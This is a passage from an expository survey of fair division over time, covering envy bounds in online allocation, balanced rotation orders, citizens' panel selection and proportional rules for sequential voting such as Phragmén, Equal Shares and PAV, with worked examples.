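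They also limit the envy at each point along the way. If no good is worth more than 1 to anyone, some allocation keeps everyone's envy below a constant multiple of *n* after every arrival. For two people, the proof marks each good with a plus if A gets it and a minus if B does. A known theorem about sums of vectors says that the planner can choose the signs so that the running total of values, as each person sees them, always stays close to zero. (If the planner cannot see the future, worst-case envy grows with the number of goods.)

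Even low envy can take the removal of many goods to eliminate. If B's envy of A amounts to 1 but each of A's goods is worth only 0.01 to B, eliminating that envy would take 100 removals. Manurangsi and Suksompong's bound on the number of removals needed at each point therefore still grows with the total number of goods *m*, but only in proportion to *n*(log *m*)².

The remaining open entries in the table have partial answers:

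- **The same goods on two days.** People can pick in turn on day 1 and in the reverse order on day 2, as Elkind and colleagues show. Anyone who picks before you on one day picks after you on the other, so you envy them on one day at most, and removing their first pick of that day is enough to end the envy.
- **The same goods on more days.** Choi and Li (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling*, prove that EF1 up to each day is possible for three days if everyone must get exactly one good a day. It is also possible over any number of days if the planner has a buffer of at least *n*/2 rounds in which to delay goods.
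- **Everyone agrees on the exact values.** Giving each new good to whoever has the least so far keeps the running total EF1. Before receiving their latest good, that person had no more than anyone else, so removing it ends any envy. If people agree only on the ranking, they may disagree about who has the least.

Cookson and colleagues asked about achieving EF1 per day together with EF1 overall, and about achieving EF1 up to each day for any number of identical days. Both questions appear to be still open in their exact form.

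### Taking turns in a balanced order

Rotating turns gives everyone the same total in the end, but some rotations are much fairer than others before then. *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (Adams and Segal-Halevi, 2026) studies this difference for *n* people who each receive exactly one of the same *n* items every day, such as household chores or places in a picking order. Each day's assignment is automatically EF1 because everyone gets only one item, and after *n* days everyone can have had each item once.

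Suppose six people rotate, each moving down one place a day and the last moving to the top. The person who starts in fifth place gets the second-worst item on the first day and the worst on the second. If each day's best four items are worth 1 each and the other two are worth nothing, the items handed out over the two days are worth 8 in total, and a proportional share is 8/6, or about 1.33. The fifth person has 0 and would have only 1 after receiving one more item, so even PROP1 fails.

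Adams and Segal-Halevi prevent this by spreading good and bad places evenly over the early days. After *t* days, everyone must have had at least *j* items from the best *jn*/*t* (rounded up), for every *j* up to *t*. With six people, this means everyone must have had one of the top three items after two days, and at least one of the top two and two of the top four after three days. A sequence that meets these conditions is PROP1 after every day for any values that fit the ranking, so the planner doesn't need the exact values that Chen's algorithm requires.

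Adams and Segal-Halevi found balanced sequences for up to 11 people, and sequences for up to 12 that meet a slightly weaker condition, which still guarantees PROP1. They also proved that no sequence can meet even the weaker condition for more than 108 people. PROP1 after every day may still be possible for larger groups, because balance is only one way to achieve it. It is not known whether a similar condition that guarantees proportionality up to two items can always be met.

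### Citizens' panels that are representative singly and together

The same conflict between time scales arises when the aim is to represent people rather than divide items among them. Some places now have permanent citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected panels of residents take turns deliberating. The German-speaking community of Belgium set one up in 2019. In *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalaycı and Micha (2026) ask whether each panel can represent the population while small groups get their share of seats over time.

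In one paper's introductory example, four groups make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the population, and each panel has four seats. The largest group is due two seats and the next largest one, but the two smallest are due half a seat each. If the two smallest groups take turns with the last seat, each panel is as proportional as it can be, and two consecutive panels together give the groups 4, 2, 1 and 1 seats, which exactly matches their shares of the population.

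Real populations don't divide so neatly, and Kalaycı and Micha therefore use a distance to measure how different two people are, which could be based on features such as region and occupation. On a panel of *k* people drawn from a population of *n*, any group of at least *q* × *n*/*k* people is entitled to *q* representatives who are close to some member of the group. "Close" means within a fixed multiple of the distance between the group's two most different members.

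A small panel chosen to represent a larger, representative panel can fail to represent the whole population. Suppose nine people sit on a line, two at position 0, one at 1, three at 10 and three at 11. A panel with one person from each position represents the population well. A second panel, made up of the people at 0, 1 and 10, passes the test for representing those four, but the third of the population at position 11 has no representative there.

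The problem goes away when the size of the large panel is a multiple of the size of the smaller one. For a series of equal panels, Kalaycı and Micha select everyone who will ever serve, put them into clusters of similar people and give each panel one person from each cluster. Every resident has the same chance of selection. Across all the panels together, a group's representative is at most 6 times as far from the group as its most different members are from each other. For each individual panel, the limit is 26 times. A representative that far away may not resemble the group much, so the guarantee for a single panel is weak in the worst case.

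The guarantee becomes much weaker if the running total must also be representative after every panel. For a series of ℓ panels, the multiple in Kalaycı and Micha's bound then grows in proportion to 4^ℓ, which is over a million for ten panels. Even this bound is for a less demanding standard, which entitles each large enough group to only one nearby representative. If individual panels don't have to be representative, a constant multiple is enough for every running total. Kalaycı and Micha leave open whether a constant multiple could be enough for both requirements together.

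## How fair can a system be when it cannot see what comes next?

Most of the fair-division results so far assume a planner who knows in advance which items will arrive and how much everyone will value them. In online fair division, a system learns about each item only when it arrives, and it must give the item to someone at once and can't take it back. *Online Fair Division* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2020) gives the examples of donated kidneys, which must go to a patient within hours, and donations to food banks. The usual ways of taking turns fail here because the item a person would pick may arrive later or not at all.

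Offline rules receive all preferences in advance, semi-online rules receive only the number of rounds, and online rules receive no information about the future.

Suppose the chatbot that helps students find university courses gives 10,000 answers and names one of four universities in each. Being named is worth between 0 and 1 to a university, depending on how well the student suits it.

### Total envy can grow while average envy vanishes

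Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time*, measure unfairness by the largest envy between any two people after *T* items:

Envy_T = the maximum over all pairs *i*, *j* of vᵢ(Aⱼ) − vᵢ(Aᵢ), or 0 if nobody envies anyone.

Here Aᵢ is everything *i* has received so far, and vᵢ is its value to *i*. This envy is cumulative because it compares running totals. A rule has vanishing envy if Envy_T / T tends to 0 as *T* grows.

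The simplest rule with this property ignores everyone's preferences and gives each item to one of the *n* people at random, with equal chances. Benade and colleagues prove that its expected envy is at most of order √(T log T / n). Without the logarithm, the scale for four universities is √(T/4):

| Number of answers | Scale of envy, in answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
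| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

Average envy approaches zero, but total envy grows tenfold from each row to the next. A university that is 500 answers behind may still mind, even though 500 is a tiny share of a million.

Benade and colleagues consider an adversary who sees who received the earlier items and sets the values of each new one to cause as much envy as possible. They first show that against random allocation, this adversary can do no better than to make every item worth 1 to everybody. Each item then raises *i*'s envy of *j* by 1 with probability 1/*n* (if *j* gets it), lowers it by 1 with probability 1/*n* (if *i* gets it), and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average change per item is zero and the variance is 2/*n*, so the variance after *T* items is 2*T*/*n*. With 10,000 answers and four universities, the gap between two particular universities is typically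 about √(2 × 10,000 / 4) ≈ 71 answers. The expected gap between the luckiest and unluckiest of the four is about 103.

The proof covers every pair at once by using Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random steps can stray from its average. The probability that any envy exceeds 10√(T log T / n) is at most 1/T. Envy can never exceed T, so these cases add at most 1 to the expected envy. In the example, the proven ceiling is about 1,517 answers, far above the 103 one would expect. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how envy grows, but much less useful for estimating its size in a particular system.

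### Low envy without lotteries

Giving each item to whoever is most envious at the time, instead of handing items out blindly, can make envy grow. Suppose two universities already envy each other a little, and the next answer is worth almost nothing to the more envious one and 1 to its rival. The rule gives the answer to the more envious university, whose envy hardly falls, while the rival's envy rises by 1. The rival is now the more envious of the two, and the same thing happens again with the values reversed. If this continues for 10,000 answers, each university envies the other by nearly 5,000, and both would prefer to swap everything they have received.

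Benade and colleagues found a deterministic rule that does work. It gives each item to whoever would make the following penalty smallest:

φ(t) = the sum over all pairs *i* ≠ *j* of C^(T−t) × exp(s × (fᵢⱼ(t) − λ))

The term fᵢⱼ(t) is how much more *i* values *j*'s bundle than its own after *t* items, λ is the rule's intended upper limit on this envy, and *C* and *s* are constants that depend on *T* and *n*. Because the penalty is exponential, one large envy adds far more to it than several small ones.

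The proof compares the rule with random allocation. If the next item went to a random person, the penalty would not increase on average, so there must be at least one recipient for whom it does not increase. The rule picks the recipient who gives the lowest penalty, so a penalty that starts below 1 also ends below 1. Any pair whose envy finished above λ would alone contribute more than 1, so no envy can finish above λ, which is 10√(T log n / n), or about 589 answers in the example. The rule is semi-online because *T* must be known in advance.

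### Why the worst case is so hard

No rule can do much better than random allocation if the adversary sees each allocation before choosing the next item. In the construction by Benade and colleagues, the adversary sets the next item's values based on how many more items one of two people, L and R, has received than the other. When they have received the same number, the next item is worth 1 to both. When L is *d* items ahead, it is worth 1 to L but only (d + 1)^r − d^r to R, where *r* is a constant below 1. When R is ahead, the two values are swapped.

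With *r* = 1/2, the first item is worth 1 to both L and R. If L gets it, the next item is worth 1 to L and 0.41 to R. If R gets that one, R envies L by 0.59, because R values L's item at 1 and its own at 0.41. If the rule repeats these two allocations 5,000 times, R's envy reaches about 2,929.

The rule can reduce the loss from each exchange by letting L get further ahead first, since the values R sees change less as L's lead grows. However, a lead of d causes envy of d^r. The best compromise is a lead of order √T, which leaves envy of order T^(r/2). The adversary can choose *r* arbitrarily close to 1, so the bound comes close to √T. With n people it comes close to √(T/n), which random allocation achieves up to a logarithmic factor.

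### Adversaries that react, adversaries that don't, and chance

In practice, usually nobody arranges the arrivals to cause envy. If an adversary chooses the worst possible values but must fix them in advance, a rule that uses randomness can do much better, because the adversary can't tell who will be behind when an item arrives. *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (Zeng and Psomas, 2019) left open how much better. *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2025) showed that envy need only grow like √(log T), which is essentially the best possible. For *T* = 10,000, √(log T) is about 3, compared with 100 for √T, although both bounds also involve constants.

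If every value is an independent random draw from the same distribution, a rule can simply give each item to whoever values it most. Suppose there are 10,000 items and two people whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person gets about half the items. The items a person wins are worth 2/3 to them on average, and those they lose are worth 1/3, so each values their own bundle at about 3,333 and the other's at about 1,667. Chance typically moves this lead of 1,667 by only about 55, so envy is extremely unlikely. With *T* items, the lead grows in proportion to *T* and the chance variation in proportion to √*T*, so the allocation is envy-free with high probability when *T* is large enough.

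The required *T* depends on the distribution. Halpern and colleagues point out that for any number of items, some distribution would leave this rule with envy of order √T. For most of the period, their own algorithm gives each item to whoever values it most. It then uses roughly the last √T log T items to reduce the envy that has built up. This keeps envy below a constant with high probability, whatever the distribution.

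| How the values arise | Lowest achievable growth of envy | Efficiency compatible with vanishing envy |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary reacts to each allocation | About √T | No guarantee above 1/*n* |
| An adversary fixes all values in advance | About √(log T) | No guarantee above 1/*n* |
| Independent draws from one distribution | Constant, with high probability | Full, if the distribution does not change with *T* |

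### The conflict between low envy and efficiency

The last column of the table comes from Zeng and Psomas. They call an allocation α-Pareto-efficient if no other allocation would make everyone more than 1/α times as well off. Random allocation achieves α = 1/*n*, and they prove that no rule with vanishing envy can guarantee a higher α against either kind of adversary.

Suppose the first 2,500 students suit university A, the next 2,500 suit B, and so on for C and D. An answer is worth 1 to the university that suits the student and 0.1 to each of the other three. If the chatbot always names the university that suits the student, each university ends up with 2,500 and none envies another. But the chatbot can't know whether students who suit B will arrive. If the later students were worth nothing to any university, B would be left with an envy of 250, because it values each of A's 2,500 answers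 at 0.1. That is 2.5% of *T*, and the share would stay the same over a longer horizon with the same proportions, so the envy wouldn't vanish.

A rule that guarantees vanishing envy must therefore divide each block almost equally. Every university then gets 625 answers from its own block and 1,875 from the others, worth 812.5 in all, about a third of what it could have received. If answers from the other blocks were worth almost nothing to it, this share would fall towards a quarter. The loss comes from guarding against the possibility that some students never come, and an operator who could accept a 2.5% gap would not need to incur it.

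Aleksandrov and Walsh give a smaller example. One person values two items at 1 and 2, and another values them at 2 and 1. To prevent envy in expectation however the sequence continues, an online rule must give each person a 50% chance of getting each item. Each person's expected value is then 1.5, although both would get 2 if each received the item they preferred.

The conflict goes away if the system knows the distribution of arrivals and successive items are independent, even when different people's values for the same item are related. Zeng and Psomas's planner first divides the types of item as though they were divisible. For example, university A might get 60% of the answers to law students and B 40%. When a law student arrives, the chatbot names A with probability 0.6. People whose values are proportional to one another may share a portion, and each item in it then goes to whichever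 of them has received the least. The outcome is always Pareto-optimal. For each pair of people, either removing one item eliminates any envy, or there is no envy with high probability over a long enough horizon.

### Reallocation and batches

Some systems can change their earlier decisions. *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* (He, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) examines how many times a college must move expensive microscopes between departments, as new microscopes arrive, to keep the division of everything allocated so far envy-free up to one good (EF1).

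For two people, the method first splits each new item in half on paper. It then trades fractions between the two until at most one item is still split, and gives that item to whoever holds the larger part. Only the item split in the previous round can change hands, so there is at most one move per round. Any rule that has no information about future items needs at least *T*/6 moves for *T* items in the worst case, rounded down, which is 1,666 for 10,000 items.

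If the future is known, two people need no moves, but with three or more the worst case still requires at least order *T* moves. If the future is unknown, He and colleagues' method needs at most order T^(3/2) moves. This could still mean many moves per item, so the method is better suited to equipment that a college can easily reassign on paper than to equipment that has to travel.

A short wait can reduce envy without any moves. Benade and colleagues show that if T items arrive in batches of *m*, such as a day's food donations, envy among n people need only grow like √(T log n / m). For 10,000 items in batches of 100, the scale without the logarithm is 10, compared with 50 for four people when items arrive singly. Their method first divides each batch so that the division is envy-free and each person has at most two fractions of items. It then assigns the split items to keep the exponential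 penalty low. They give no fast general method for finding the first division.

### How much a forecast is worth

Vanishing envy is a much weaker guarantee than EF1. In *Online Fair Division with Additional Information*, Neoh, Peters and Teh (2025) show that with no information about the future, no online rule can guarantee PROP1 (proportionality up to one good) or even a small fixed fraction of EF1. They then ask what guarantees two kinds of forecast would make possible.

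The simpler forecast is the total value of everything that will arrive, as each person sees it. Scale this total to 1 for each of the four universities, so that a proportional share is 1/4. When an answer comes up, the rule calculates for each university

the value it has so far + 3/4 × the most valuable answer it has missed, counting the new one as missed.

If this reaches 1/4, the university drops out, because it is already sure of PROP1. The new answer goes to the remaining university that values it most. For *n* people, the fraction 3/4 becomes (n − 1)/*n*. The rule guarantees PROP1 for any number of people and EF1 for two. For three or more, no rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of EF1, even when the totals are known.

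A more detailed forecast gives how often each value will occur, but not in what order. With this forecast, a rule can guarantee everyone slightly more than 3/4 of their maximin share. Your maximin share is the most you could be sure of getting if you divided all the items into *n* bundles, one per person, and received the worst one. The rule plans a picking order for an imaginary sequence in which everyone's best items come first. As each real item arrives, the rule simulates the remaining picks and gives the item to whoever would choose it.

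Two people can even have an allocation in which removing any single item, however small, would end the envy. Neoh and colleagues conjecture that no rule with these frequencies can guarantee EF1 for three or more people, but they leave the question open.

Forecasts don't have to be exact. If the chatbot knows only that a university's total will lie between 80 and 100, the university still gets at least 80% of the PROP1 guarantee. The guarantee for maximin shares also weakens gradually as the forecast frequencies become less accurate.

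Restricting how much values can vary is another way to avoid the worst case. *Online Fair Division for Personalized 2-Value Instances* (Amanatidis, Lolos and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person has one high value and one low value, which may differ between people. With n people and no forecast, its algorithm gives everyone at least 1/(2n − 1) of their maximin share after every item, and eventually at least 1/4. For four people the first guarantee is 1/7, and no deterministic rule can improve on it at every step.

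Looking ahead briefly helps more. If the next *n* − 1 items are known, where *n* is the number of recipients, the rule can keep the allocation envy-free up to two goods at all times and up to one good after every *n* items. A busy service with four recipients could get this foresight by holding each request until three more had arrived.

### The amount of envy along the way

These guarantees mostly concern the size of envy, not how long it lasts. In *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026) measure the maximum envy after each round and add up the results, so an imbalance counts for more the longer it lasts. Unlike the online results, their analysis assumes that the planner knows every future item and value. Benade and colleagues use "cumulative envy" differently, to mean the envy between running totals at one moment.

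They use an example with two people who agree on all values. Suppose 100 small goods arrive, worth 0.99 each, followed by one good worth 100:

| Allocation | Envy at the end | Envy summed over all 101 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All small goods to A, the large one to B | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| Small goods in turn, the large one to either | 100 | 149.5 |

The allocation that is fairest at the end gives B nothing for 100 rounds. The alternative is almost even until the last good, but then leaves one person far ahead. If no goods followed the large one, summing envy over time would greatly understate the lasting disadvantage, because the sum counts the final gap only once.

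The sum is hard to minimise even when the future is known. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, and that unless P = NP no efficient algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the minimum. Both results hold even if everyone values the items identically. Some planners can also choose the order of the items, as a food bank with several pallets in storage might. In that case, if people agree on the values, a simple greedy method comes within a factor of 3/2 of the minimum for two people and *n*/(n − 1) for *n* people.

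### Which assumptions does a live assistant meet?

A live assistant usually can't take an answer back, so the assumption that allocations are final fits it. For example, a chatbot can't undo the attention a student has already given to one university. Reallocation is more realistic for commitments that haven't yet taken effect, such as next week's list of featured creators.

The assumption that a system sees everyone's values before it decides is much less realistic. A chatbot sees the student's question, but it may learn only months later, if ever, whether naming a university led to an application. Benade and colleagues study the case where values appear only after each allocation. Random allocation keeps its guarantee because it doesn't use the values, but no deterministic rule can guarantee vanishing envy. A rule that relies on estimated values is therefore only as trustworthy as the estimates.

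Most of the theorems also assume that the values of the items a recipient gets add up. Benade and colleagues defend this by arguing that people usually use items independently when the items arrive at different times. That seems reasonable for 20 answers to 20 different students, but not if the answers mention a course with ten places left, since further mentions are worth little once it is full. These models also assume a fixed set of recipients, whereas users and suppliers come and go.

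The assumption that requests arrive independently at random fits most services poorly. Questions about courses bunch before application deadlines, and the answers students get can affect what they and others ask next. A model that fixes values in advance can account for deadlines but not for these reactions. A model with an adversary that reacts can account for both, but it is probably too pessimistic, because students don't choose their questions to make universities envious.

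Recipients may have reasons to behave strategically. Aleksandrov and Walsh describe a rule that gives each item to someone who has received the fewest items so far among those who want it. Under this rule, a person can gain by declining a popular item now to keep their priority for a later one that fewer people want.

An assistant also has no natural last round, but the penalty rule and the repair phase both need one. An operator could restart with a new one-month horizon each month, but the remaining envy might then favour the same party every time. If each month's bound is proportional to the square root of the number of items that month, the envy over twelve equal months could add up to √12, or about 3.5, times the bound for a one-year horizon. Carrying the balances forward would avoid this, but the operator would have to keep a record for each recipient.

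A live assistant is probably best placed to use forecasts. An operator with a year of logs can estimate how many law students and engineering students will ask next month without predicting the order they will arrive in. Neoh and colleagues suggest grouping students by type in this way to convert counts of requests into the value frequencies their method needs. The operator would still have to know how much each university values each type of student.

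## How can a sequence of shared answers represent every group?

The online results so far concern items that each go to one recipient. When everyone receives the same answers, there are no separate bundles to compare, so researchers count how many answers suit each person or group. They usually use a model from voting theory in which, each round, every voter approves some of the available options and a rule selects one winner for everybody. Voters who approve the winner count as satisfied in that round. The options and the voters' preferences may change from round to round.

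Martin Lackner introduced this model in 2020 under the name perpetual voting. Its rules give more influence to people who have done badly in past decisions. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, illustrate the idea with eight friends who go out to dinner every weekend. Five always want pizza and three always want curry, so a majority vote would choose pizza every time. One of Lackner's rules instead gives each friend a weight of 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the number of dinners so far that suited them, and picks the option whose supporters have the larger total weight. Pizza wins the first dinner by 5 to 3. Its supporters' total weight then falls to 2.5, so curry wins the second by 3 to 2.5. Over eight dinners, the friends have pizza five times and curry three times.

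### How long can one person go unsatisfied?

Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, use the term "dry spell" for a run of rounds that never satisfies a particular voter. The rule in the dinner example puts no limit on dry spells, because it counts how often people have won and ignores when. If one voter has won 100 rounds and another has won 50, the first can lose the next 50 rounds in a row while the second catches up. A longer history could make the wait longer.

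A rule called Perpetual Reset does limit how long a voter can go without a win. It raises a voter's weight by 1 after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. With *n* voters, no dry spell can reach 2*n* − 2 rounds, so for 12 users the longest possible one is 21 rounds. If the users took turns choosing, nobody would wait more than 11 rounds. Lackner and Maly still consider turn-taking unacceptable, because each decision reflects one person's wishes however many others object. They also show that any rule with a limit as short as turn-taking's must, in the worst case, base arbitrarily many rounds on only one voter's opinion.

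A limit on dry spells can still leave a voter very poorly served overall. The limit for Perpetual Reset, for example, allows a voter to get a suitable answer only once in every 21 rounds. Kozachinskiy and colleagues therefore study the total number of rounds that fail to satisfy a voter. If two people always want opposite things, one of them must be dissatisfied at least half the time, so a better guarantee is possible only when conflicts are rare. With two options, they measure conflict by the conflict number, the largest number of rounds in which any one pair of voters has no option that both approve.

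Majority voting can fail badly even if no two people conflict more than once. Suppose 21 people make ten decisions between options *a* and *b*. One person always insists on *a*. In each round, two people who have not yet objected to anything insist on *b*, and the other 18 accept either option and so vote for both. Option *b* wins every round by 20 votes to 19, so the same person loses all ten. Choosing *a* every time would have disappointed the other 20 people only once each.

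Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that always siding with whoever has lost most often can still leave someone unsatisfied in about half the rounds. A more moderate rule works better. It multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed factor slightly above 1 after each loss, then picks the option whose opponents have the lowest total weight. With two options and at most one conflict per pair, the proven limit on anyone's losses over *T* rounds grows like T^(2/3), or about 464 for 10,000 rounds before constants and logarithms. The best possible growth is about √T, or 100 losses, but the only known way to find a strategy that achieves it is a brute-force search that takes exponential time.

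### How much can a group claim?

Guarantees for individuals don't give larger groups more influence. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study guarantees that do. A group *S* agrees in a round if all its members approve at least one option in common. If it agrees in *k* rounds, its entitlement is

⌊k × |S| / n⌋ rounds,

where |S| is the number of members, *n* is the number of voters and the brackets mean rounding down. A quarter of the voters who agree in 12 rounds, for example, can claim three. Three standards interpret this claim differently:

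- Justified representation (JR) requires only that if the entitlement is at least one round, some member approves at least one winner.
- Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires the number of rounds whose winner has the approval of at least one member to reach the entitlement. It can be a different member each time.
- Extended justified representation (EJR) requires at least one particular member to approve that many winners.

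EJR implies PJR, which implies JR. Each also has a weak version that protects only groups that agree in every round. The standards apply to every possible set of voters, so nobody has to define the groups in advance.

A group's entitlement depends on both its size and the number of rounds in which its members agree. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025) show in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* that a more generous formula, under which a third of the voters could claim a third of all rounds if they agree in at least that many, can't always be met. Suppose six voters make three decisions. In round 1, every pair of voters has an option that only those two approve. In rounds 2 and 3, each voter approves only an option of their own. Under the more generous formula, each pair could claim one round. But the three winning options can satisfy at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 voters, so at least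 one pair gets nothing. Under the actual formula, a pair that agrees once can claim ⌊1 × 2/6⌋ = 0 rounds.

### Four voters and eight rounds

Chandak and colleagues use a small example to show how PJR and EJR differ. The table lists the options that each of four voters approves.

| Voter | Rounds 1–6 | Rounds 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | a, b |
| 2 | a, c | a, c |
| 3 | d | e |
| 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 agree on *a* in all eight rounds, so they can claim 8 × 2/4 = 4. Voters 3 and 4 agree on *d* in six rounds and can claim 3. Now compare two sequences of winners by how many rounds satisfy each voter:

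| Winners in rounds 1–8 | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first sequence meets PJR because four of its winners are approved by voter 1 or voter 2, which is all PJR requires for this group. But only voter 1 approves of *b* and only voter 2 approves of *c*, so each voter approves of the winner in only two rounds. The sequence fails EJR because neither voter reaches the group's entitlement of four. The second sequence meets EJR and is better for all four people.

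EJR guarantees the full entitlement to only one member of a group, but it also gives the others some protection. In the earlier example, six of the 12 users want concise answers to all 12 prompts, so one of them must get at least six. The other five still agree in every round, so one of those must get at least five, and so on down to one answer for the last user. This reasoning guarantees the six users an average of at least 3.5 concise answers, a little over half of the six guaranteed to one member. Because these users all want exactly the same thing, any answer that suits one suits them all, and each gets at least six. The lower figures matter when members of a group also have tastes that they don't share.

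### Sequential Phragmén

Three rules show what is needed to meet these standards. The oldest comes from a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for Swedish parliamentary elections, and Lackner and Maly adapted it to perpetual voting. Each decision adds a load of 1, which is divided among the supporters of the winning option. A voter's load is the sum of their portions so far.

In each round, the rule works out how each option's supporters could share the new cost so that the highest load among those who pay is as low as possible. Supporters who already have a high load pay nothing. If the payers end up with equal loads, each has

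(the payers' current loads added together + 1) / the number of payers.

The option with the lowest result wins, and the rule updates the loads of those who paid.

Suppose three voters always want concise answers, two always want detailed ones and one always wants cautious ones, the same proportions as in the 12-prompt example. The table shows the load each group's members would have if their option won.

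| Round | Concise (3 voters) | Detailed (2) | Cautious (1) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | Concise |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | Detailed |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | Concise |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Concise (tie) |
| 5 | 4/3 | 1 | 1 | Detailed (tie) |
| 6 | 4/3 | 3/2 | 1 | Cautious |

After six rounds everyone has a load of 1, so the pattern repeats. Twelve rounds produce six concise answers, four detailed ones and two cautious ones. Lackner and Maly point out that when each user has fixed preferences and approves only one option, the rule is the same as the D'Hondt method for allocating parliamentary seats to parties. That method always gives a group at least its proportional share, rounded down. It can also give a group more than its share rounded up. In the table, the concise users win three of the first four rounds, although their exact share is two.

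Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR, and an example shows why. Suppose the voter who wants cautious answers, who has a claim to two satisfying rounds out of 12, had only one. Their load would never have exceeded 1, so a cautious answer would always have left it at 2 or less. Any option that won instead must also have left its supporters with loads of 2 or less. The 11 rounds the voter lost would have added a total load of 11 to the other five voters. But those five could have carried at most 10, so this cannot happen. The argument works even if the other five change their minds every round.

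The rule uses no information about future rounds or when the sequence will end, so PJR holds for the running total after every round. This is a form of anytime fairness. The rule also limits dry spells to 2*n* − 2 rounds, or ten in this example.

The rule does not satisfy even weak EJR. In a counterexample by Chandak and colleagues, ten voters with fixed preferences make ten decisions. Three approve *a* and *b*, four approve *a* and *c*, two approve *b* and *c*, and one approves only *b*. The rule alternates between *a* and *b*. The six voters who approve *c* have a claim to six rounds with a winner they approve, but each gets only five, while the three who approve both *a* and *b* get ten.

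### The Method of Equal Shares

The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter a budget of 1 and sets the price of a decision at *n*/*T*, so together they can afford exactly *T* decisions. Supporters of an option split its price equally, except that anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever they have left. In each round, the rule selects the option whose largest individual payment is smallest.

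With the same six voters and 12 rounds, the price is 6/12 = 1/2. A concise answer costs each of its three supporters 1/6, a detailed one costs each of its two supporters 1/4, and a cautious one costs its single supporter 1/2. The rule therefore selects concise answers for six rounds, until those three voters have no money left, then four detailed answers and two cautious ones. The total is again 6/4/2, but the voter who wants cautious answers waits ten rounds for the first one.

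The method satisfies weak EJR. A group that always agrees and can claim *ℓ* rounds is large enough to buy an option it agrees on for at most 1/*ℓ* per member. As long as every member can still pay that much, the rule never charges any of them more, so no member can run out of money before being satisfied with *ℓ* decisions.

Groups that agree only early on have much less protection. Suppose there are three voters and six rounds. Voter 1 wants *a* in the first three rounds and approves nothing after that, while voters 2 and 3 want *b* throughout. Voter 1 can claim ⌊3 × 1/3⌋ = 1 round. But *b* costs its supporters 1/4 each and *a* would cost voter 1 the full 1/2, so *b* wins the first three rounds. By the time voters 2 and 3 have spent their budgets, voter 1 no longer approves anything, so the sequence fails even JR.

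In this example the method stops before it has decided every round, so another rule has to make the remaining decisions. Chandak and colleagues prove that PJR holds whenever the method decides all the rounds itself, but EJR can still fail. In one case, three of eight voters agree in the first ten of 16 rounds, which gives them a claim to three decisions. The other five voters spend their budgets on those ten rounds. Afterwards, each of the three wants something different and can afford only two decisions.

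### Proportional Approval Voting

Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which goes back to a proposal by Thiele in 1895, scores whole sequences and chooses the one with the highest total. For each voter, the first round that satisfies them adds 1 to the sequence's score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. In the four-voter example, the sequence that meets PJR but not EJR scores about 6.67, and the one that meets EJR scores about 8.33.

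The diminishing fractions make the rule proportional. With 6 concise, 4 detailed and 2 cautious answers, removing a concise answer would lower the score by 1/6 for each of three voters, or 1/2 in all. Removing a detailed answer would lower it by 1/4 for each of two voters, and removing a cautious one by 1/2 for one voter, so the total loss is 1/2 in every case. Adding an answer would raise the score by only 3/7 if it were concise, 2/5 if detailed or 1/3 if cautious, so no exchange improves the score.

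PAV satisfies EJR. Finding the sequence with the highest PAV score is NP-hard, but Chandak and colleagues show that a simpler search also satisfies EJR. The search starts with any sequence and changes one decision at a time for as long as a change raises the score by at least *n*/*T*². It finishes in polynomial time, and the resulting sequence satisfies EJR even if another sequence scores higher.

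Weighting people by 1/(1 + *s*), as in the dinner example, is a round-by-round version of PAV. It works well when everyone has one fixed favourite, but in general it fails even weak PJR.

### What must a rule know about the future?

| Rule | What it must know in advance | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of rounds | No | Yes | No |
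| PAV | All preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three satisfy weak PJR. No one knows whether any online rule can satisfy weak EJR, and Chandak and colleagues show that such a rule would settle a major open problem about electing committees.

Elkind and colleagues prove that no semi-online rule can guarantee full EJR. Suppose eight voters make eight decisions, and in each of the first four rounds every voter wants something different. If this continued through all eight rounds, each voter would be entitled to get their choice in one of them. The rule therefore has to satisfy a different voter in each of the first four rounds. Otherwise, more than four voters would still be waiting with only four rounds left.

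In the last four rounds, the four people who have already had their turn start to agree, while the other four still want different things. The new group has half the voters and agrees in four rounds, so it can claim two, and EJR requires one of its members to have two satisfying rounds. Each has had only one. But the four voters still waiting need all four remaining rounds. If the later votes had been known in advance, a rule would have satisfied those four voters first and then used the last four rounds for the option that the others share.

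PJR doesn't cause this problem, because the new group's members have already had four satisfying rounds between them. Whether those rounds should count is debatable, because the members didn't yet agree on anything and each was satisfied in only one of them.

### Checking a record, and groups that partly agree

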